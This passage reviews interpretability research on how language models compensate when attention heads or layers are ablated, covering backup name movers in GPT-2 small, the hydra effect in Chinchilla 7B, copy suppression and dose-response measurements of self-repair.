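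The two networks in the formula differ only in whether the heads outside the circuit are working. With the circuit intact, the outside heads changed the score by 0.46. After the worst removals from the circuit, they changed it by 3.09, so the circuit is missing heads that matter a great deal when certain circuit heads are removed. Wang and colleagues could not say what the missing heads do. One of the greedy sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and most of the sets were similar mixtures with no obvious meaning.

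The 13-head circuit did about as badly as the larger circuit in the greedy search, but random and class-based removals already showed that it was incomplete. Adding the backups and the other missing heads therefore improved results under those removals but made little difference in the worst cases found by the greedy search.

A circuit could satisfy completeness trivially by including the whole model, so Wang and colleagues paired it with minimality, which requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other heads in the circuit for which

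|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The definition allows for redundancy by letting the researcher remove a head's substitutes first. With previous-token head 2.2 already gone, for instance, removing its partner 4.11 lowered the circuit's score from 2.28 to 1.31. All 26 heads passed, but some only just. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 were worth 0.04 each, about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference, and they reached even that only after the removal of many other heads.

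### Comparing each head before and after

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by searching again after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this search. The researcher supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grows when S is also ablated.

Let z be the model's logits. Ablating a head u changes them by

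δ(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)

in the intact model, and by

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

when S is already missing. The score is the difference in size between these two changes:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally scores zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Computing E doesn't require the correct answer. A head that matters equally before and after S is removed scores zero, even if it matters a lot.

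Two propositions support the method. The first is that measurements of each head in the intact model can fail to tell a backup from a head that does nothing. There exist a model, a primary set S and two heads b and n with the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect in the intact model, such that

E(δ(b)) = E(δ(n)) = 0, but E(δ(b | S)) > 0 and E(δ(n | S)) = 0.

The proof is a small example. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is missing, and let a be 1 when b is present and 0 when it is ablated. The logits are

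z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)a]w,

where z₀ is a constant and w is the change in the logits that carries the behaviour. The bracket is an OR gate with S and b as its inputs. While S is present, a has no effect, so both the ablation effect and the gradient of b are zero. The head n does not appear in the formula, so its values are zero too. Once S is gone, the bracket equals a, and ablating b removes w. Any score that uses only a head's own measurements in the intact model must give b and n the same value.

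The second proposition identifies what the before-and-after comparison measures. Let I(T) be the interaction among a group of heads T, which adds to their single effects when all of them are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty subset R of S.

The effect of removing S and u together includes the interactions of all their subsets. Subtracting the effect of removing S alone cancels every term that does not involve u. Subtracting δ(u) as well leaves only the interactions between u and members of S. With three name movers in S, there are seven: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures their sum without computing each one.

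For a head with no effect in the intact model, the score equals the size of this sum. For other heads, the score includes an extra term that depends on whether the change reinforces the head's original effect. Interactions can cancel one another, so a head with a low score may still depend on S.

On this task, the full ranking took 283 passes over the prompts. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would have taken 567.

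### How much the backups do

Gong and colleagues first measured how redundant the name movers are. In their set-up, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.28.

| Heads ablated | Sum of their separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

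The joint loss is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate losses. With the name movers as A and the backups as B, the interaction formula gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Each group can therefore partly compensate when the other is ablated. Random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

Even the eleven heads are not the whole story, because the model still chose the right name on 71 per cent of prompts without them. Gong and colleagues also traced how much each group of heads wrote directly towards the right name and away from the wrong one:

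| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 points and the other heads gained 1.16. On these figures, about half of the compensation came from heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled as backups.

To check that the backups' response protects the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to respond. The backups were still contributing their usual amount, so this extra loss came from preventing them from contributing more.

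The 0.28 is 11 per cent of 2.57, about twice the 5 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for ablating the same three heads. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zero and used 96 prompts from one template, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates. Such choices can change a circuit's score, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* used this circuit as its main case study of the problem. It also noted that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but scored it by ablating whole heads. No two of the seven earlier studies it compared had used the same ablation method.

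### Recovering the backups

Gong and colleagues then tested whether, among the 141 heads that aren't name movers, their ranking placed the eight backups above the rest. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
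| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal, and the exact measure matters less. The same gradient method's AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938 when Gong and colleagues subtracted its score before the removal from its score afterwards. Even at an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were in the top eight places, and about six were in the top 20.

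The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall effect on the output. With these sets, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Leaving name movers out of the primary set did less harm than adding unrelated heads. The AUC was 0.94 with only one name mover in the set, but fell to 0.74 when four unrelated heads were added to the three name movers.

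The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by measuring heads after ablating the name movers, and the new method looks for changes after the same ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without ablating anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little to the intact model's output. They found five, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

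That second list also limits what the first proposition means in practice, because the proposition covers only measurements of each head by itself, and real backups leave other traces in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 for the original eight, almost as good as the new method. Ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96, although that requires knowing what a name mover does. The backups in GPT-2 small are thus hard to find by ablating heads one at a time, but they can be detected without ablating anything.

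### A narrower measure of incompleteness

Gong and colleagues also asked whether the heads they found would make the circuit more complete. They compared how much the model and the circuit each lose when the name movers, S, are removed:

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M without S)] − [F(C) − F(C without S)]|.

D was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the top eight heads from their ranking reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. For the documented circuit, which includes the original eight backups, D was 0.30.

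D is easier to pass than completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense because it tests only one removal. A circuit can respond correctly to losing the name movers and still fail on the mixed sets that the greedy search found. A low D also doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, regardless of their effects before it, lowered D to 0.18, although only one of the eight was a documented backup.

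Gong and colleagues therefore ran the opposite test as well. They ablated the name movers together with each set of eight candidates. The target was the logit difference after ablating the name movers and the documented backups. On average, the logit difference was 0.99 from the target for the conditional co-ablation set, 1.24 for random sets and 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects. Conditional co-ablation beat random sets by a fairly small margin on this measure.

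No other model has a documented set of backups, so the evidence beyond GPT-2 small is less direct. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a random token sequence that had already occurred once. They ablated each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more that their method selected. The selected heads did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ten random ones, depending on the model. The average across families was 6.7 times, or about 3.6 without the most extreme model.

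A harder comparison used the next ten induction heads in each model. Ablating the heads chosen by the new method did more damage than ablating these in five of the eight models. The heads chosen by the best gradient method did slightly more damage on average than the new method's, at 6.9 times the damage from random heads. These results show that the selected heads matter when the primary ones are missing, but a head can matter then without being a backup.

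Gong and colleagues checked this more directly in GPT-2 small by removing four groups of heads and measuring how much repair each head did after each removal. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### A search that found no backup

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looked for backups with a different method and found none. Its prompts came in pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. In each of the four models, the researchers removed the whole circuit they had found for this distinction and reran the search algorithm on the remaining connections. No replacement circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.001.

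They then repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges, so a replacement could still use most of the circuit. The table compares the score of the best replacement they found with the whole network's score when the same 20 edges are ablated.

| Model | Whole network without the 20 edges | Best replacement circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
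| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The two columns are almost the same because ablating the 20 edges is also a keep test on all the other connections. If those connections together score only 0.014, a search among them has little chance of finding a circuit that works, and could do so only by leaving out connections that were working against the behaviour. The second search partly rules out that possibility, but otherwise it mostly repeats the remove test.

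The paper acknowledges that a backup might be too large and spread out for this kind of search to find, or might appear only with different prompts or a different measure of the behaviour. The search could also miss a backup because of which connections it removes. One of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If a backup also needs that information, removing the connection disables the backup along with the original.

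The same procedure could easily have missed the backups in the name task. Ablating the four S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference of Wang and colleagues' circuit to 0.24. The full model must have done badly too, because removing whole classes of heads always gave small incompleteness scores. The eight remaining backup name movers could not restore the correct answer without the signal that distinguishes the two names. GPT-2 small apparently has no adequate backups for selecting the name, although it has them for copying it.

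In the animacy circuits, the later MLPs contribute most directly to the preference for a person or a thing. Ablating only those MLPs, with the early layers intact, would more closely match the experiment that revealed the backup name movers.

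## Recalling facts in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues left open whether models compensate for missing heads outside their one task. A team at Google DeepMind soon found that a much larger model does something similar when it recalls facts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer at a time and saw a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads whenever someone cut one off. (They admit that the name is loose, since sometimes only one attention head becomes more important.)

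The model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and follows the design of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and all were on facts the model could recall. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

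McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last word of the prompt. They used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its output from each of 15 other prompts in the collection, and averaged the 15 effects. Results varied widely between individual replacements, but on average the replacements reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to about zero.

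### Direct and total effects

The score, Y, is the logit of the token that is most likely under the intact model, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Unlike a logit difference between two sports, Y increases when a layer raises the logits of all sports equally.

Let a be a layer's normal output and ã its replacement. The layer then has two effects on the score:

direct effect = Y(ã, with all other layers held at their normal outputs) − Y(normal)

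total effect = Y(ã, with later layers free to respond) − Y(normal)

The total effect is what a remove test measures, and it takes a second run of the model. The direct effect needs almost no extra computation, because the logits come from a sum to which each layer adds its own term. The layer's direct contribution to the answer is

c = [a G W / σ], read at the answer token.

W is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. Just before that conversion, the network divides the stream by its overall size, σ, and multiplies it by learned weights, G. McGrath and colleagues kept σ at its value from the intact run so that the contributions of all the layers add up. Ablating the layer removes c and adds the same quantity computed from ã. The added quantity is usually negligible because the other prompts have other answers, so the direct effect is roughly −c.

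They expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and also deprives later layers of information they may need. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller. The two measures also disagreed about which layers mattered, except near the end of the network.

As expected, ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers supply information that later layers turn into an answer. In the last few layers, the two effects were nearly equal, since little of the network was left to respond to the ablation. Surprisingly, in the layers between, those that contributed a lot directly to the answer were much less necessary than their contributions suggested.

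### Which later layers respond

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues computed every layer's direct contribution in the intact model, then ablated one layer and recomputed them all. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, which normally raises the answer's logit a lot. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed.

In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the leading answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When the attention layer was ablated, these MLPs lowered it less. The logit therefore recovered both because another attention layer added more to it and because several MLPs subtracted less.

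These measurements cover only what each layer contributes directly to the answer. An ablated layer may also have supplied information that later layers use for other purposes, and the attention layer that responds to the ablation may or may not replace that information. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once.

They illustrate the two responses with a toy network whose output is

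y = x + f(x, u).

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is a later component that can respond to x. The researcher ablates x by setting it to zero. Two choices of f leave y unchanged:

- **Erasure:** f = −x.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

| Network | Output with x intact | Output with x ablated | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
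| Erasure | 0 | 0 | −u | 0 |
| Self-repair | u | u | −u | 0 |

Self-repair and erasure produce identical effects but call for opposite conclusions about x. Under self-repair, x supplies the entire output of the intact network, and the remove test does not show this because f takes over when x is removed. Under erasure, f always cancels x, so x never influences the output, the total effect of zero is correct, and the direct effect is misleading.

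*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a real case of this in a four-layer transformer, where some later heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. An early head's measured direct contribution therefore includes content that later heads remove before it can affect the answer.

Partial versions of the two networks are closer to what happens in a language model. Suppose x writes 10 points in both. In one network, a backup adds 7 points when x is missing. In the other, a later component always subtracts 70 per cent of what x writes, so the intact network scores 3. Ablating x lowers the score by 3 points in both networks, but a keep test can tell them apart. If the researcher replaces the later component's output with zero, x alone scores 10 in both. That equals the intact score of the network with the backup, but is more than three times the intact score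 of the network with erasure.

Self-repair and erasure can both contribute to the gap between a layer's direct and total effects, so the gap alone doesn't show that a remove test has understated the layer's importance. That depends on how much of the gap comes from each.

### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues added up the responses of all the later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct contribution after the ablation − direct contribution before it), summed over every later attention and MLP layer.

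With σ held fixed, the total effect is the direct effect plus the compensation. For each ablated layer, they fitted a straight line relating the compensation to the direct contribution removed by the ablation, across the 1,209 prompts. A slope of 1 would mean later layers made up for the whole loss. The share of variance explained measures how closely individual prompts follow the line.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, if a layer contributes 2 logits, later layers restore about 1.4, and ablating it lowers the final logit by only about 0.6. The slope was below 1 for every attention layer past layer 13, so on average compensation restored only part of the loss.

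The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92 per cent of the variance. The size of the response was therefore highly predictable from the size of the loss, but the response could have restored much less than 92 per cent of that loss.

McGrath and colleagues credit the 92 per cent to the hydra effect, but their breakdown suggests that it came mostly from MLPs suppressing less, with little contribution from attention layers. When they ablated early layers, later attention layers provided most of the response. The MLPs' share grew as the ablated layer got deeper, and at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, they accounted for almost all of the response by erasing less.

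A remove test on one of these middle layers makes the layer look about a third as important as its direct contribution suggests. The layer still looks somewhat important because the repair is incomplete, but the test can rank layers in a different order from their direct contributions. If a layer contributes 2 logits and the repair restores 70 per cent of that, its measured effect is 0.6 logits, which ranks it below a layer that contributes 0.8 logits with no repair. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are also more likely to withstand ablation.

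McGrath and colleagues came across the effect while trying to automate ablation studies, and it creates a problem for that project. A search that removes components in order of total effect relies on a measure that only partly reflects how the intact network works. The effect also raises the problem of preemption, and they suggest that formal theories of causation might help decide whether the active layer or its backups should count as the cause of the answer.

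### Heads, ordinary text and larger models

Whole layers are large components to ablate, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. For the open model Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

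Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, so the effect does not depend on factual prompts or on removing a whole layer. But it was much less regular than the fit at layer 23 might suggest. For a single head, the repair ranged from negligible on some tokens to more than the original loss on others. Rushing and Nanda traced erasure by the MLPs to small sets of neurons that differed between prompts. They attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to the final rescaling step, which McGrath and colleagues held fixed when measuring direct effects.

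A more recent study returns to the name task and compares models of different sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit, much like the name movers in GPT-2 small. Other heads, which they call copy-suppression heads, attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. These do roughly what the erasing MLPs do in Chinchilla. Gupta and colleagues split the result of each ablation into

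output loss = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution removed, R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest.

They then ablated enough heads in each of six Pythia models to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. In a separate run, they held the suppression heads and the main responding heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate.

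| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Output loss | Output loss with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads that support the right name made the model favour that name slightly more. A removal test would have missed these heads or even classed them as harmful. In Chinchilla, the important layers stayed visible because repair was incomplete, but researchers evidently cannot count on that.

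The larger models repaired less of the loss. The 2.8B model repaired 46 per cent, and the 6.9B and 12B models each repaired about 32 per cent. The 6.9B model is nearly the same size as the one McGrath and colleagues studied, but its lower figure does not contradict their 70 per cent, because the task, ablation method and unit of ablation were all different.

One reason for the trend is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The net response of the other attention heads also shrank with size, to only 0.07 logits in the 12B model, but this figure is misleading because preventing the main responding heads from adjusting increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90 per cent of the positive response in that model, and only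 one in the 1B model. They suggest that some of the many changes in the larger model may cancel out, but have not tested this.

They also checked that compensation does not require deleting a head's output. In the 410M model, they rounded the weights of ten heads to 4-bit numbers with a deliberately crude method. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by only 0.54.

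### Dropout and other explanations

Wang and colleagues guessed that models compensate for ablations because dropout trains them to work with some parts missing. That can't be the general explanation, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout and it compensated anyway. Dropout could still strengthen compensation in models trained with it.

The effect is puzzling in a model trained without dropout. Layers aren't ablated in normal use, so the ability to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training causes a kind of natural dropout. If weight updates occasionally break a component, networks that still work without it will do better during training, even if the ability is useless afterwards. They offer no evidence for this. They also mention superposition, which others had suggested as a possible cause. In superposition, a network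 represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

Alternatively, the responding components may have a function in the intact model, and compensation may be a side effect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers routinely counteract each other even without ablation. They compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly had similarities of zero or above.

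The opposition depends on what the earlier layer writes. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. They caution that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state and that this apparent self-repair may have a separate cause.

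Their explanation is that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove the first two. They have not tested this. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, so it is unlikely to be the same as the late erasure in Chinchilla.

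The two model families without the pattern were GPT-2 and Phi. Both include dropout after the attention and MLP blocks, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is why they lack the pattern. If they are right, dropout discourages one kind of correction between layers, even if it encourages backups.

Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression plays a similar role in normal operation. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead peaks before the last layer and then declines. Suppression heads may develop to correct this overshoot. If so, ablating the heads that cause the overshoot would automatically leave less to correct. Across training checkpoints of four Pythia models, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together, which fits the idea but does not establish which causes which. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further, arguing that self-repair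 in general comes from opposition already present in the intact model.

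## Judging statements true or false in four language models

When a later component makes up for an ablation, it may have been inactive until then, or it may have been counteracting the ablated component all along and now has less to counteract. An ablation study can't distinguish these cases because it compares the intact model with one damaged version of it, and the later component's contribution shows the same rise in both.

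### Causes of self-repair known by 2024

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. Self-repair was too irregular to fit any simple rule, such as later layers restoring 70 per cent of whatever a head contributed. They concluded that it was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation", but they found partial explanations.

One is the final rescaling step, in which the network divides the residual stream by its overall size, σ. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream to some smaller size, σ′, so every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

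change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Their estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30 per cent is rough, because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100 per cent. The uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret.

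Neurons in the last MLP layer also compensate for an ablated head. In over 40 per cent of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least a tenth of what the head had contributed. Most of the neurons that responded most strongly suppressed the correct token in the intact model, and suppressed it less after the ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

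The clearest example of a component that consistently counteracts others is attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. It is one of the two heads that lower the logit of the correct name in the name-completion task. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the head to suppressing words that the model was already predicting, it kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the output across ordinary text.

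A head like this causes self-repair automatically, because if the name movers stop predicting "Mary", it has no prediction to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair.

Much of the rest came from the backup heads. When the name movers predict a name, the suppressing heads attend to that name more and lower its logit. The backup heads attend to it less, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Ablating the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup heads' contribution. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what the backup heads respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the name made little difference to most backup heads.

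Rushing and Nanda suggested that backup heads can do a job but don't when an earlier head has already done it. On this view, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves a running guess at the next token. An early head copies the name and leaves a signal that the copying is done. If that signal is missing, a later head copies the name instead. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and start doing so in the name task when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

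They also found a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution falls in proportion to how much of its own output they add to its input. However, some heads, including the induction heads and those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have substitutes.

### Putting every ablation on one scale

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the components that appear to compensate were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. A single ablation can't show whether a component switched on or followed a steady trend, so they varied the signal by degrees.

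Four models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Only the pairs that a model judged correctly were used, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

Let a be a component's output on the statement that the model is reading, a′ its output on the partner, and v the value that the researcher puts in its place. The dose is

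dose = (v − m) / h, where m = (a + a′)/2 and h = (a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the component intact. At 0, its output is the same for both statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. At −1, its output is the one it would normally have for the partner statement, so its signal is inverted.

A hypothetical neuron might output 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner, and 4.5 on average over all statements.

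| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal output | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its output on the partner | −1 | −1 |
| The average, 4.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

On both statements, zero ablation makes this neuron produce a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as normal, which is wrong for the true statement and correct for the false one. It would remove the signal only if the midpoint were zero, which Ahmad and colleagues say is rare for neurons that specialise in a task.

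Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose on an individual pair can be far from 0. If a neuron's outputs on the two statements barely differ, even a small distance from the midpoint is a large dose, and the doses in this study reached 5.1. With resample ablation, the dose depends on where the replacement comes from. Another statement from the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether it is true or false. Unrelated text gives whatever dose corresponds to the neuron's usual output.

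This may explain some of the irregularity in earlier studies, because the dose varied unintentionally between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues did not check this against those studies' data.

### One or two neurons and what opposes them

Ahmad and colleagues chose which components to test by looking only at the weights. They kept components that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "illusion", in English or another language. Most were single neurons, and the rest were small parts of attention heads or directions in a layer's output.

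In each model, one or two of these neurons, which they call the core, account for much of the verdict. They measured this by inverting the core's signal. The margin in the table is the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one, summed over a true statement and its false partner.

| Model | Core neurons | Intact margin | Margin with the core inverted | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
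| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

Inverting a signal is a bigger change than removing it. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change, removing the core's signal would have only about half the effect of inverting it. Even with the core inverted, all four models still favoured the right answer on average, so other parts of the network must also support that answer.

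Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later components contribute at each dose. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose in both runs, and recorded how much the margin fell. This is the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, E followed roughly a straight line:

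E(dose) = own + gain × dose.

The gain is how much the contribution changes per unit of the core's signal. The own term is the contribution at dose 0. The core provides no information about the verdict there, so the own term must depend on information that reaches the component by other routes.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, associated with the word "false", is an example. On true statements, its own term is −0.404 and its gain is −0.399. In the intact model these add up, so the neuron lowers the margin by 0.80 logits. With the core's signal removed, it lowers the margin by only 0.40. An ablation study would count the difference as 0.40 logits of self-repair, even though the neuron still pushes the model away from the right answer.

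| Dose | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

The last two doses give the core an inverted signal stronger than any it would normally carry. The response levels off at those doses, so Ahmad and colleagues apply the law only between +1 and −1.

They call a component with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. A counterweight reduces the damage from an ablation. A relay passes on part of the core's signal, so removing the signal also removes some of the relay's support, which adds to the damage.

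One counterweight neuron in Gemma lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 logits in the intact model but raised it by 0.47 logits when the core was inverted. It opposed the core in both cases, but an inverted core supports the wrong answer, so opposing it helps the right one. This neuron alone restored 17 to 25 per cent of the margin lost through the inversion, depending on whether the statement was true or false.

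### How good the evidence for the law is

Of the 97 components outside the core, 81 come late enough in their model to respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues found a gain reliably different from zero in 68 of these: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. A nonzero gain shows that a component responds to the core, but not how closely its response follows a straight line. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be very different among other components, because the researchers chose these ones for their links with words about truth.

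To test whether contributions changed linearly with dose, they fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then compared its predictions with the contributions measured at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of a component's range. The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Mistral had the lowest figure, and the line for one of its stronger counterweights predicted no better than a constant.

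A curve through the same three points fit better still, with about a sixth of the squared error after weighting for precision. The responses are therefore smooth and close to linear, but the results do not establish that they are exactly linear. The results are evidence that most of the components tested do not stay idle until the signal falls below some level and then switch on sharply.

The gains are also somewhat related to the trained weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes in matches the directions each later component reads. Within each model, components with a closer match tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The match does not predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with a component's total contribution in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the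 gain. The same components responded in the base versions of the models, which rules out instruction tuning as the source.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three neurons they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because their experiment replaced one realistic activation with another. Deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, but this kind of replacement need not. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not carry over to deletion. Ordinary ablations can therefore involve both rescaling and counterweights, which weakens the case for a single explanation.

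The main experiments cover one task and one answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. A counterweight also responds to more than the core. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues think other components spread across the network may also drive the response, but they have not mapped these components.

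### The name-completion heads again

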